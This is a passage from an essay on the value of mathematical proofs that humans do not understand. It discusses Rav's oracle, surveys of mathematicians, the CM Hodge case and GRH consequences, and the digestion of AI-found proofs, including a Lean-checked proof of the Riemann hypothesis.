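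Yehuda Rav defended a similar view with a thought experiment in *Why do we prove theorems?*, published in 1999. He imagined a machine called Pythiagora that could instantly and infallibly answer any yes-or-no question in mathematics, so nobody would need a proof to find out whether a conjecture was true. Rav thought this would leave mathematics much poorer, because proofs are where mathematicians find new concepts and methods. He regarded theorems mainly as tags that help people locate this knowledge.

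One of his examples is Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Attempts to prove it helped produce sieve methods, which mathematicians now use on many other questions about primes. If Pythiagora had answered "yes" in 1742, people would have had the answer without the methods.

Imagining an infallible oracle helps because its answers would leave no doubt about whether a theorem is true. Very probable answers would leave some doubt. In *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, Don Fallis quotes David Harel's joke that such answers are good enough for "petty, down-to-earth matters such as wealth, health, and survival", but not for mathematics. If mathematicians still lacked something after hearing the oracle's answer, it would have to be something other than certainty.

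Rav is right that a bare answer doesn't come with a method. His argument that bare answers have little value is weaker. Suppose you asked Pythiagora about all 2,016 pairs of squares you could remove from a chessboard. It would answer "no" for 992 of them and "yes" for 1,024. If you marked the results on a board, you would probably notice that colour made the difference, and you would then be close to the explanation. A mathematician could use the oracle in the same way on harder problems, and could also test each lemma before spending a year trying to prove it. People would still have to choose good questions and recognize the patterns, but the answers would help them understand.

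Many people would keep looking for a proof of Goldbach's conjecture after they had the answer, though the example also assumes they would stop. We can expect this because, as Avigad points out, mathematicians often publish new proofs of known theorems. But Thurston's experience suggests that some people would stop looking.

Rav distinguished ordinary proofs from formal derivations, so he might have thought that the RH file had more in common with Pythiagora than with a proof in a journal. But the file has one great advantage over the oracle, because it must contain any method that Claude used, and people can look for it.

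Collas is close to Rav's position. He calls theorems the "residue" of mathematical work and human understanding its product, and writes that "An oracle answers; a science explains". But he still sees some worth in theorems, because people use them to pass understanding on. The mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026) is more willing to value an answer for its own sake. He writes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* that knowing a statement is true can have enormous value whether or not he finds the proof illuminating. If an AI settled a question that had bothered him for years, he would be very interested, but he wouldn't consider the work done until he understood what made the answer true. Idrissi's view seems a better conclusion to draw from Rav's thought experiment than the idea that answers hardly matter.

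### What mathematicians say when researchers ask them

Thurston and Rav made claims about what mathematicians want, but those claims may not be true of other mathematicians. In *As Thurston Says*, Hanna and Larvor contrast Thurston's essay with the views of equally distinguished mathematicians who use digital technology and describe their work very differently. If practices vary this much, a few quotations from famous people are poor evidence of what mathematicians in general do.

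Keith Weber and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos asked mathematicians why they read published proofs. In 2011 they reported interviews with nine research mathematicians, and in 2014 they published a survey of 118 mathematicians at leading American departments. The survey results largely agreed with the interviews. Mathematicians said they commonly read published proofs to gain insight, not to check whether they were correct. They looked for the main ideas and methods, tried out steps on examples, and based some of their confidence on the reputation of the author and the journal.

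This partly supports Thurston. The survey recorded what people said about their reading, which may differ from what they do. It also concerned published proofs, which referees had already accepted, and people who feel sure that a theorem is true will read its proof for something else. The survey therefore shows that mathematicians want insight as well as truth, but not that they would give up much truth to get it.

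In 2021, Mejía-Ramos, Matthew Inglis and two colleagues asked 38 mathematicians to compare several proofs of the same theorem, two at a time, and choose the more explanatory one. The researchers combined the choices into a ranking of the proofs. The mathematicians agreed very closely, which suggests that "explanatory" means something fairly definite to them. Some of their judgements conflicted with philosophers' claims about particular types of proof, so philosophers can't safely rely on their own intuitions about examples.

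Other studies found much less agreement. Inglis and Andrew Aberdein asked 255 mathematicians how well each of a long list of adjectives described a proof they had in mind. The answers varied along four dimensions, which the researchers called aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. Beauty was almost unrelated to simplicity. When the same researchers later asked mathematicians to rate a single proof on those dimensions, the ratings differed widely on all four.

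Mathematicians can even disagree about whether an argument is valid. In a study published in 2013, Inglis, Mejía-Ramos, Weber and Lara Alcock showed 109 mathematicians a short argument from undergraduate calculus. Some judged it a valid proof and others did not, and most of those who accepted it didn't change their minds after hearing an objection. The argument was probably a borderline case, so the result doesn't show that mathematicians disagree this much about ordinary papers. A kernel would settle such a disagreement, at least once the readers had agreed on a formal version of the argument.

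The tasks were too different to show that mathematicians agree more about explanation than about correctness. Choosing the better of two proofs is easier than judging one proof alone, and the 38 mathematicians all compared proofs of the same theorem. Nobody has shown that they would agree as well about the CM proof or RH.

Whether people find a proof explanatory can also depend on how it is presented. They usually judge it from one text or one talk, but Wagner (2026), in *This proof which is not one*, argues that what counts as the same proof depends on the context. A Lean file and a good lecture could present what is arguably the same proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and a mathematician who had seen both might reasonably call only the lecture explanatory.

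## What can be done with a theorem whose proof nobody understands?

A mathematician can often use a theorem as a black box, relying on its statement without knowing anything about its proof. Kim can use OpenAI's CM Hodge result this way because his work depends on the theorem's statement, not its proof.

### What the CM Hodge case states

The points a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers, form a square grid in the complex plane. We can treat two points of the plane as the same if whole-number steps across and up lead from one to the other. This leaves only one square of the grid, whose opposite edges join to make a torus, the surface of a doughnut. You can add points on a torus, much as you add hours on a clock. The equation y² = x³ − x describes this particular torus. An abelian variety is a torus of any dimension that polynomial equations can describe.

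Doubling every point of the plane sends grid points to grid points, so it also makes sense on the torus. So does multiplying by any other whole number, but for most grids, multiplying by any other kind of number does not. The square grid can also be multiplied by i, which rotates the plane by a right angle and maps the grid onto itself, and this extra symmetry is called complex multiplication. In higher dimensions, an abelian variety has complex multiplication if it has as many commuting symmetries of this kind as its dimension allows.

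Hodge classes concern the smaller shapes inside an abelian variety. Call the square torus E, and consider the surface E × E, whose points are pairs (x, y) of points on E. Each of the conditions x = 0, y = 0, y = x and y = ix defines a curve on this surface. These four curves are algebraic subvarieties, meaning that polynomial equations describe them. Each curve has a cohomology class, six numbers that describe how the curve wraps around the holes in the surface.

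The class of an algebraic subvariety has rational numbers and fits the complex structure of the surface in a particular balanced way. A Hodge class is any class with both properties, whether or not anyone has found a subvariety it comes from. The Hodge conjecture is that every Hodge class is a combination of the classes of subvarieties, with rational coefficients. On E × E, combinations of the classes of the four curves give all the Hodge classes of this kind. The fourth curve exists only because of complex multiplication, which therefore creates both an extra Hodge class and the curve it comes from.

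The extra classes are much harder to explain in four dimensions. In the 1960s David Mumford found a CM abelian variety of dimension four with Hodge classes that nobody could build from subvarieties of dimension three, the only kind that existing theorems provided. Cao recounts in *André Weil and the Hodge Conjecture* that Weil heard about the example in 1965 and quickly saw that it belonged to a family. Markman found the subvarieties for Weil's classes in dimension four only in 2025. According to Broe and Jiang, this settled the Hodge conjecture for every abelian variety of dimension five or less.

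That September, Li (2026) went a little further in *The Tate conjecture for powers of abelian fourfolds* and proved the conjecture for every power of a four-dimensional CM abelian variety A (A × A, A × A × A and so on). The manuscript that OpenAI released in October covers CM abelian varieties of every dimension.

### Why this would help Kim

Kim studies Shimura varieties, which are spaces that number theorists use to connect equations with symmetries. On many of them, each point represents an abelian variety. *Transcending Algebraic Geometry* (2026) describes the space of all abelian varieties of a given dimension as, in some sense, the main example in higher dimensions. The CM points of this space are the points that represent CM abelian varieties.

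Number theorists often want to work modulo a prime p, which means keeping only the remainders after division by p. This works for equations such as y² = x³ − x, including the equations of a subvariety, but not directly for a Hodge class, because its definition relies on complex numbers. The problem arises on Shimura varieties where each point stands for an abelian variety with some chosen Hodge classes, since it is unclear what a point should stand for modulo p. If the Hodge classes come from subvarieties, the equations of those subvarieties can be reduced modulo p, and the difficulty largely goes away.

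The CM case covers only very special abelian varieties, but Taira Honda and John Tate showed in the 1960s that reducing them modulo p gives every abelian variety over a finite field, up to a simple kind of map called an isogeny. The finite field may need to be enlarged first.

Because the Hodge conjecture remains unproved, number theorists have had to work around it. In 1982 Pierre Deligne proved that Hodge classes on abelian varieties share an important property with the classes of subvarieties, even when nobody can find the subvarieties. *Abelian motives and Shimura varieties in nonzero characteristic* (2025) explains that this result greatly simplifies the theory of Shimura varieties over the complex numbers. Modulo p, however, much of the work of the last 30 years has gone into building by other means what would follow from a good theory of motives, one that incorporates the Hodge conjecture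 and two related conjectures.

Мамров's summary of Kim's remarks doesn't identify the technical difficulties that the AI proof removed, but Kim's papers contain plausible candidates. In *Uniqueness and functoriality of Igusa stacks*, Kim (2025) studies Igusa stacks, which in the best-understood cases group together points of a Shimura variety modulo p that are connected by certain isogenies. Earlier constructions relied on what the points stand for, or on detailed models of the Shimura variety modulo p. Kim instead defined Igusa stacks by a list of properties that mentions neither, and proved that at most one object can have them all.

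In *Igusa Stacks and the Cohomology of Shimura Varieties II* (2026), Daniels, van Hoften, Kim and colleagues used this definition to construct Igusa stacks for a larger class, the Shimura varieties of "abelian type". They couldn't do this directly, so they used a third variety to link the variety they wanted to a better-understood one, whose points stand for abelian varieties with Hodge classes. They then used class field theory to build Igusa stacks for a much simpler family, and combined these with the known stack for the better-understood variety to get a stack for the third variety. Finally, they carried that stack over to the variety they wanted, which took a less obvious argument because of "subtleties of 2-categorical nature". *Igusa stacks for certain abelian-type Shimura varieties* (2026) gives a more concrete construction, but only for a special class.

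Daniels and colleagues took a longer route to their main theorem to avoid assuming the Hodge conjecture. If the conjecture were proved for CM abelian varieties, so that their Hodge classes were known to come from subvarieties, Kim could perhaps describe the points modulo p more directly and leave out some of the steps in that longer route in later work. He could use the result without understanding its proof.

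### Milne's implication

The CM case also has a consequence for the Tate conjecture that was worked out 27 years before OpenAI's manuscript appeared. The Tate conjecture resembles the Hodge conjecture but applies to other number systems, including finite fields.

Over the field of remainders modulo p, raising every coordinate to the power p maps a variety to itself. This map also sends any subvariety with equations over that field to itself, so it changes the subvariety's class only by a standard scaling. The Tate conjecture is the converse, that every class changed only by this scaling comes from subvarieties.

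When Tate proposed his conjecture, he could see no direct logical connection with Hodge's, according to *The Work of John Tate* (2012). Pohlmann found one in 1968, when he proved that the two conjectures are equivalent for CM abelian varieties. A later result, stated by Milne (1999) in *The Tate Conjecture for Certain Abelian Varieties over Finite Fields*, is that if the Hodge conjecture holds for all CM abelian varieties, then the Tate conjecture holds for all abelian varieties over finite fields.

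Milne's argument starts with an abelian variety over a finite field and a CM abelian variety that reduces to it. If the Hodge conjecture holds for CM abelian varieties, every Hodge class on the CM variety comes from subvarieties, and reducing their equations modulo p gives subvarieties over the finite field. These may not account for every class that the Tate conjecture covers, because an abelian variety can gain new classes when it is reduced. Milne showed that they do account for every such class when combined with the subvarieties whose dimension is one less than that of the whole variety.

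Anyone who accepts the CM Hodge case can draw conclusions from it without reading OpenAI's manuscript. It immediately implies the Tate conjecture for these varieties, which means, among other things, that you can find how many independent subvarieties an abelian variety has by counting the solutions of its equations over larger and larger finite fields. *Hodge structures of CM-type* gives a simple proof of Hazama's result that the CM Hodge case also implies a stronger version of the Hodge conjecture for the same varieties.

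Milne's implication covers only finite fields. Broe and Jiang wanted to prove the Tate conjecture for four-dimensional abelian varieties over larger fields in which p also equals zero, so they needed new arguments about the symmetries of those varieties.

### Theorems that assumed the generalized Riemann hypothesis

Number theorists have used the Riemann hypothesis as a black box for much longer, even though they had no proof of it. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians have proved hundreds of conditional theorems, which begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then". Many of them assume the generalized Riemann hypothesis (GRH), the version for Dirichlet L-functions, which are sums like the zeta function with a weight on each term.

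GRH controls how evenly the primes are spread among remainders. For example, every prime except 2 and 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9. Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the number of primes below one million with each ending as 19,617, 19,665, 19,621 and 19,593. A smooth estimate is about 19,657 for each. If GRH holds, the errors never grow much faster than the square root of the limit, which is 1,000 when the limit is one million.

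In 1976 Gary Miller published a test for primes that relied on GRH. To test whether 2,047 is prime, you subtract 1 and halve the result until it is odd, which gives 1,023. You then choose a base smaller than 2,047, raise it to the power 1,023 and find the remainder after division by 2,047. If 2,047 were prime, the remainder would have to be 1 or 2,046. This follows from Fermat's little theorem and the fact that, modulo a prime, only 1 and −1 have a square equal to 1. Base 2 gives a remainder of 1, so 2,047 passes. Base 3 gives 1,565, so 2,047 can't be prime. It is 23 times 89. If you can halve more than once, as with some other numbers, the test has a few extra squaring steps.

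A number that fails for any base isn't prime, but passing proves it prime only if you test enough bases. Under GRH, we know how many are enough. The bases that wrongly let a composite number pass follow a pattern that can be detected using Dirichlet L-functions, and GRH implies that some small base breaks it. Eric Bach proved in 1990 that, under GRH, every odd composite number n fails for at least one base no larger than 2(ln n)². This bound is about 116 for 2,047 and at most about 106,000 for a 100-digit number. Looking for a factor of a 100-digit number by dividing by every number up to its square root could take up to 10^50 divisions.

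The proof of GRH makes the results of Miller's test unconditional without any change to the program. If a 100-digit number passes for all 106,000 bases, we can now conclude that it is prime without assuming GRH.

The gain is smaller than it sounds, because mathematicians could already prove that a number is prime in other ways. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published a test, now known as AKS, that doesn't rely on any unproved hypothesis. Its running time grows only as a fixed power of the number of digits, so it settled the main theoretical question 24 years before anyone proved GRH. Miller's test is faster in theory. With fast multiplication, doubling the number of digits makes it take roughly 16 times as long, compared with about 64 times for the best-known improvement of AKS. In practice, people who need a proof tend to use methods based on elliptic curves, which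 handle a 100-digit number easily, and people who don't need one are satisfied with testing a few random bases.

GRH adds much more to a problem of Euler's. He used certain numbers, which he called *idoneal* (suitable), to recognize large primes. For example, he used 1,848 to show that 18,518,809, which is 197² + 1,848 × 100², is prime. Euler found 65 idoneal numbers, the largest of which is 1,848. Peter Weinberger's work in 1973 implied that at most two more could exist, and that there are none if GRH holds. Checking more numbers by computer could never have shown that the list was complete, because a missing one might have been too large to reach. The proof of GRH shows that it is complete, and nobody needs to understand the proof to use that result.

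### Artin's conjecture and the limits of the statement

Other theorems need more than GRH. The decimal expansion of 1/7 repeats the block 142857. For a prime p, the repeating block of 1/p has at most p − 1 digits, so this six-digit block is as long as possible. The block for 1/11 is 09, which has only two digits. Emil Artin's 1927 conjecture implies that 1/p has the longest possible block for infinitely many primes p, and that these make up about 37.4% of all primes. The conjecture also covers bases other than 10.

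Christopher Hooley proved Artin's conjecture in 1967 under an extended version of the Riemann hypothesis. The block for 1/p is too short exactly when some prime q divides p − 1 and 10 to the power (p − 1)/q leaves a remainder of 1 modulo p. For 11 this happens with q = 5, because 10² is 100, which is one more than a multiple of 11. On average, q = 2 rules out 1/2 of all primes, q = 3 rules out 1/6 and q = 5 rules out 1/20. In general the share is 1/(q(q − 1)). The proportion of primes that survive every q is therefore

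1/2 × 5/6 × 19/20 × 41/42 × …

which is about 0.374.

These shares are averages, and the actual counts differ from them slightly. Since there are infinitely many values of q, the small errors could add up to more than the answer itself. Hooley needed the extended hypothesis to keep their total small.

The extended hypothesis is about number fields, which you get by adding solutions of a polynomial equation to the ordinary fractions. Each number field has its own zeta function, and the hypothesis is that the corresponding zeros also have real part 1/2. For each q, Hooley used a field that contains the qth roots of 1 and of 10.

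GRH does cover some number fields. If you add i to the fractions, the zeta function of the new field is the ordinary zeta function multiplied by one Dirichlet L-function, so GRH covers its zeros. The same approach works whenever the field's symmetries commute, meaning that the order in which you apply them doesn't matter. But Hooley's field for q = 3 has symmetries that rearrange the three cube roots of 10 in all six possible ways, and their order does matter. Its zeta function has a factor that isn't a Dirichlet L-function, and GRH doesn't apply to that factor.

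Someone has to return to the method of the RH proof to prove the extended hypothesis. Alpöge wrote in his announcement that he expected the method to reach it "with more time". Nine days later, Cook reported in *Progress toward proving the Extended Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Axiom had used the techniques from the GRH proof to cover "totally real" number fields. Each of these fields is formed by adding to the rational numbers a solution of a polynomial equation whose solutions are all real. Axiom's result does not cover Hooley's fields for any q above 2, because they contain roots of 1 that aren't real. Hooley's proof of Artin's conjecture therefore remains conditional.

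Axiom's progress shows that the RH proof contains techniques that work beyond the original theorem. People may not need to understand these techniques for them to be useful, because an AI might be able to adapt a formal proof that no person can explain. In October, Aaronson (2026) argued in *The Mathocalypse* that mathematicians who understood the ideas in OpenAI's papers could do many new things with them. He considered this a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, but acknowledged that people could instead leave both the understanding and the applications to AI.

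Xie gives an example of a useful result found inside a proof. One OpenAI manuscript proves that any three-layer circuit solving a certain problem must be very large. Xie's survey uses a lemma from the middle of that proof to derive a lower bound on circuit size at every fixed depth from three upwards. A mathematician who knew only the main theorem would have had no reason to expect this, since the theorem covers only depth three.

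### What a bare answer is worth

A reliable yes or no also affects what people try next. Weil doubted the Hodge conjecture, and Cao quotes him telling Tate that it was up to Tate and Mumford to find subvarieties for the new classes, while he would try to show there were none. At least one of these efforts could not succeed. Similarly, mathematicians spent 80 years trying to prove the unit distance conjecture before OpenAI's model disproved it. An early answer to either question could have saved people years of work.

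It might also have held up later work. At a conference about ten years after his exchange with Tate, Weil was still discussing ways to attack the Hodge conjecture. Benedict Gross, who was looking for a thesis topic, was in the audience and adapted Weil's ideas to prove a different result. When Gross explained it to Deligne, Deligne was so struck that he asked whether Gross had proved the Hodge conjecture. A few weeks later Deligne sent him a three-page manuscript, which grew into the 1982 theorem that people who study Shimura varieties still rely on. If someone had consulted an oracle like Rav's in 1965, Weil would probably have dropped the subject, and it is hard to know when Deligne's theorem would have appeared.

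This is a good argument for continuing to think about a problem once we know the answer, but a weak argument for preferring not to know it. Many failed attempts at famous conjectures lead nowhere, and people rarely write histories of those attempts.

Some experts also care less about the answer than outsiders might expect. *Abelian motives and Shimura varieties in nonzero characteristic* quotes Deligne's remark about the Hodge conjecture, "For me it is motives, not Hodge, that is crucial". He would be just as happy with another algebraic notion that served the same purpose. On this view, the CM case is valuable mainly for the theory that people can build on it. It therefore needs to be true, but they can start building before they understand why.

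### Building on an uncertified proof

People who use the theorem as a black box need to know that it is true, and for the CM case there is still no certificate. If the proof is wrong, their own results may be wrong too.

Errors in OpenAI's release led to three withdrawals within 24 hours (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). According to Xie, the CM proof doesn't cite the withdrawn paper on eight-dimensional varieties, so that paper's failure doesn't directly affect it. But Xie lists several places in the proof's roughly 3,900 lines where a specialist should check that the sign conventions are consistent, and identifies a claim about continuity as a central step to check.

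Some of OpenAI's manuscripts already depend on others. The remaining papers in the CM family use the CM theorem. OpenAI's proof that no algorithm can decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions depends on two more of its manuscripts, neither of which anyone has verified. The more unchecked results a paper relies on, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong. If a paper relies on ten, each with a 98% chance of being correct, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are correct is about 82%.

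Kim's field has faced this problem with human proofs. Part of his paper with Daniels and colleagues compares two versions of the local Langlands correspondence, which links symmetries in algebra with symmetries in number theory. One version depends on work by James Arthur, who had relied on several of his own preprints that never appeared. Kim and his coauthors explain this in a footnote, adding that other mathematicians have since filled most of the gap, leaving one missing result, the twisted weighted fundamental lemma. Readers can therefore see what the theorem still depends on.

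Mathematicians could write "assuming the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties" at the start of any theorem that needs it. Number theorists did this with GRH for decades, and when the proof arrived they only had to delete the assumption. Broe and Jiang were less cautious. Their review of earlier work includes the Tate conjecture for all abelian varieties over finite fields, and a reader who takes the result from there may not realize that it rests on an unchecked manuscript.

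Milne's implication also offers a way to test the CM case without reading the proof. *The Tate and Standard Conjectures for Certain Abelian Varieties* (2021) points out that if one of the related conjectures, the Hodge standard conjecture, failed for a single abelian variety, the Hodge conjecture would be false. Nobody has found such a failure. In the weeks before OpenAI's release, Broe proved the Tate conjecture for four-dimensional abelian varieties over finite fields, and Li extended this to their powers. Both results would follow from the CM case, so they support it, at least in low dimensions, but they don't show that OpenAI's argument is correct.

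A similar check has already confirmed part of another OpenAI result. In October the company claimed that Dirichlet L-functions have no zeros with real part above 7/8, which GRH implies. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified only RH, but Alpöge's Lean proof also covers GRH, and Sutherland and Rubinstein checked the GRH part separately. Anyone who built on OpenAI's claim can therefore rely on GRH instead, even if the October argument contains a mistake.

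Kim has some protection too, because he, Daniels and their colleagues proved their theorem by the longer route, which doesn't need the CM case. Any later result that skips those steps will depend on OpenAI's proof until someone certifies it or finds another way to avoid it.

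## Can people come to understand such a proof afterwards?

Kim can use the CM Hodge case before anyone explains it, but few mathematicians want to leave a theorem unexplained. Some now use "digestion" to mean turning a correct proof into one that people can follow, teach and reuse. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, used the term in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. McBurnett reports that Tao wanted mathematicians to care less about who proves a theorem first and more about the later stage when it is "given its right proof rather than its first proof".

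By early December 2026, two weeks after the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis, people could follow the end of the argument, which deduces the hypothesis from a bound on sums over primes, but they couldn't explain why the bound holds.

### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

Alpöge and Claude found the proof in about six weeks. According to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October with an idea from OpenAI's release and ends on 16 November with the generalized Riemann hypothesis (GRH).

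Alpöge says he chose the direction. He had noticed two different ideas in a simplified version of the problem, and he guided Claude to a more realistic setting where they might work together. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He credits Claude with many surprising steps, including the one the hardest part of the proof depends on, and admits that he has not mastered large parts of the proof. A sceptic might think him too generous to Claude, since he works for the company that sells it, but he has no obvious reason to exaggerate how little of the proof he understands.

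He published only the Lean files, which contain almost no comments. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, puts the number of theorems and lemmas in them at around 819,000. According to a footnote to the announcement, a written version had run to more than 250,000 pages. The mathematician Thomas Bloom said this length surprised him more than the claim itself.

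According to Le Fil IA's *« C’était une blague »* (2026), Alpöge explained on 23 November that he had meant the figure of 250,000 pages as a joke, and apologized for the confusion. Another account of his message, 自由時報's *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (2026), adds that Claude had in fact written the pages, but that they were useless as a proof for people to read. The first theorem explained how real numbers compare in size. The page count showed only how much an AI could write, though many readers had taken it as a measure of how much there was to understand.

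Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, his colleague Frank Calegari (blogging as Persiflage, 2026) asked whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash instead. Calegari wrote that in the past a proof could exist only if its author understood it, and that this is no longer true. He compared Alpöge to someone who finds a book in an enormous library and takes it off the shelf, though he later agreed with a critic that this made Alpöge sound too passive. Everyone can now try to read the proof, and Calegari ended his post by saying that the work on RH can now begin.

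### How a bound on the primes implies RH

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated atlas with links to the Lean files, describes the argument as one hard estimate followed by two well-understood steps. The estimate is an upper bound on certain sums over primes. The first step shows that this bound rules out zeros to the right of the line where the real part is 1/2. The second step uses the symmetry of the zeros about that line to show that there are none to the left either.

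The sums count primes and their powers, with weight ln 2 for every power of 2, ln 3 for every power of 3, and so on. To find the total for a number y, you multiply the weight of each prime power n up to y by y/n − 1 and add the results. For y = 10, the prime powers 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 give a total of about 9.11. A smooth estimate of the total is y ln y − (1 + γ)y, where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. This gives about 7.25 for y = 10. G(y) is the total minus the estimate, so G(10) is about 1.86.

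Each zero that RH concerns adds a wave to G(y). If the zero has real part β, the wave's height grows in proportion to y^β. If RH holds, the waves together keep G(y) within about 0.046√y of 1.84. A zero to the right of the line would add a wave that eventually swung much farther in both directions.

Suppose we could prove only that for every exponent θ above 1/2, there is a constant C such that G(y) is at most Cy^θ for all y from 1 upwards. This places no limit on how far G falls, but a lemma that Edmund Landau published in 1905 shows that it would be enough to prove RH.

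Landau's lemma applies to functions that are never negative, such as f(y) = Cy^θ − G(y). Consider the integral

F(s) = ∫ f(y) y^(−s−1) dy, for y from 1 to infinity.

The integral is finite for large real s because y^(−s−1) shrinks quickly. As s decreases, y^(−s−1) shrinks more slowly, and the integral may become infinite once s drops below some number b. By the lemma, F must then have a singularity at b itself, so F cannot continue smoothly past that point on the real line.

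To see why, suppose F continued smoothly past b. Its Taylor series around b + 1 would then converge at some real numbers slightly less than b. At those numbers, every term is an integral of f(y) times a power of ln y and other positive factors, so no term is negative. You can therefore sum the terms inside the integral, which gives the original integral for F. That integral would then be finite at those numbers, but it is supposed to be infinite below b.

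For our choice of f, we can also write F in terms of the zeta function:

F(s) = C/(s − θ) + ζ′(s)/(ζ(s)s(s − 1)) + 1/(s − 1)² − (1 + γ)/(s − 1)

The second term has a singularity at every zero of ζ. But ζ has no zeros on the positive real line, and the singularities at s = 1 cancel, so F has no singularity at any real number greater than θ. By Landau's lemma, the integral is finite at all those numbers. It is also finite for every complex s with real part greater than θ, because the imaginary part of s doesn't affect the size of y^(−s−1). F therefore has no singularities to the right of θ, so ζ has no zeros there. Since θ can be as close to 1/2 as we like, ζ has no zeros with real part greater than 1/2.

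The bound in the new proof is weaker than the one Landau's lemma needs. It holds only in certain windows, each running from a number Y to Y^(3/2), for example from 10,000 to 1,000,000. There are windows as far out as you like, but the sums might rise much higher between them. The proof also combines several such sums, with positive weights so that the effect of a zero can't cancel out.

Landau's lemma doesn't apply because f might be negative between the windows, so the proof uses high derivatives of F. Taking the kth derivative of F multiplies the function inside the integral by (−ln y)^k. When k is large, nearly all of the integral comes from a narrow range of ln y. You can choose k so that this range lies inside a window, where the bound holds. A zero to the right of the line would make the derivative larger than the bound allows.

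Two kernels have checked this deduction separately, with the bound on the windows as an explicit assumption. On 2 December, Holtz (2026) gave a short version in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* that needs the bound only on average, at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. Its sums include only inert primes, which remain prime in a larger number system. For example, 3 remains prime in the Gaussian integers, but 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i). A zero could cancel out of such a sum, so Holtz uses the quadratic large sieve to choose a version in which it does not. The paper does not derive the arithmetic bound, which is the difficult part.

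### The arithmetic behind the bound

Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who in the late 1960s found a new way to prove a version of RH for curves over finite fields. To limit how many solutions an equation could have, Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a repeated root at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, counting a root of multiplicity 10 as ten roots. If it has a root of multiplicity 10 at every solution, there can be at most ten solutions. The method naturally gives an upper bound, which is also what the new proof needs.

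Multiplicity is much harder to define for whole numbers than for polynomials. You can recognize a repeated root by differentiating the polynomial, but there is no obvious way to differentiate the number 7. The new proof imitates multiplicity with theta lifts. A theta lift turns an automorphic form, which is a highly symmetric function, into another one with a different group of symmetries. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude proposed a chain of about √X theta lifts, so a sum up to one million would need about 1,000 of them. Alpöge thought this suggestion alone would astonish mathematicians.

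Knowing that the proof uses such a chain does not explain why the chain gives the right bound. The atlas lists other ingredients, including Galois representations and bounds from Iwasawa theory, each of which takes years to learn. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. On 24 November, Buzzard summed up the position as "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

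In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador tries to measure how widely the proof ranges by comparing five Lean proofs, whose files he sorts into 35 fields of mathematics. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis spread over 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29% of its links between steps joined different fields. These figures are rough, because a program assigned the fields from the names of files and results, and Zador is not a mathematician. But they fit what number theorists have noticed. A specialist in one of the fields might understand part of the proof quickly, and people may have to put the explanation together from several such parts.

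### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge predicted that others would simplify the argument massively, "likely immediately". On 25 November, five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a new version they had written with Claude. It proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length.

Volunteers had already tried to shorten the original by deleting everything that the final theorems didn't use. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) reports that this could remove only about 8% of the code, and that the trimmed version never compiled. The proof therefore used nearly all of its code, however inefficiently. The volunteers also found that the final argument made up only 6.6% of the proof, and the rest built the tools for it. Even that 6.6% is more than a million lines, so Sernau's whole proof is much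 shorter than the original's final argument alone. The reduction came from rewriting the mathematics more concisely in Lean, and Alpöge had already admitted that his code was full of rubbish.

The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while the new version takes an hour or two on an ordinary 12-core machine. Jay estimates that a written account might now take fewer than 1,300 pages. The estimate uses the ratio of pages to code in Claude's 250,000-page text, which is a poor guide to how a person would write. But if it is even roughly right, the proof would be about as long as Aschbacher and Smith's two volumes on quasithin groups, which people have read.

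Sernau's team recommends reading a separate, readable edition of the proof rather than the compact one. The readable edition has about 300,000 lines of code, four times as many as the compact edition. Documentation and blank lines make up more than a third of its full text. A compact proof can be harder to follow because it may save space by using one very general lemma for several purposes, or by leaving a program to find a step that a reader would want to see.

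Still, shrinking the proof from 17 million lines to 300,000 makes a great difference. A group of people could divide the shorter version between them, and the documentation would help each person find where to start. According to Torres, Scott Aaronson expected that distilling the ideas would take years, and he may be right even though the code shrank within a week.

### Explanations written with AI

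Mathematicians also began to write about the proof in ordinary mathematical language. On 21 November Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide, written with Claude and two other AI tools, and a second version the next day ran to 265 pages. The guide covers only the ordinary zeta function and is meant as an account in the style of classical number theory. It deduces RH from an upper bound, labelled (M), and two estimates for Dirichlet characters, the weights that appear in Dirichlet L-functions. It proves the two estimates from published theorems, at least for suitably chosen primes.

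The guide reduces (M) to 13 numbered hypotheses in classical terms. It proves none of them outright, though it identifies what it takes from the Lean proof. As mathematics, it is therefore a conditional theorem and not a proof of (M). Because Lean has checked the proof, nobody has to worry about RH while working on these hypotheses, which show readers where the explanation is still missing. Rubinstein also works out the simplest case in full. It involves the lemniscate, a figure-eight curve closely related to the square torus with its extra symmetry.

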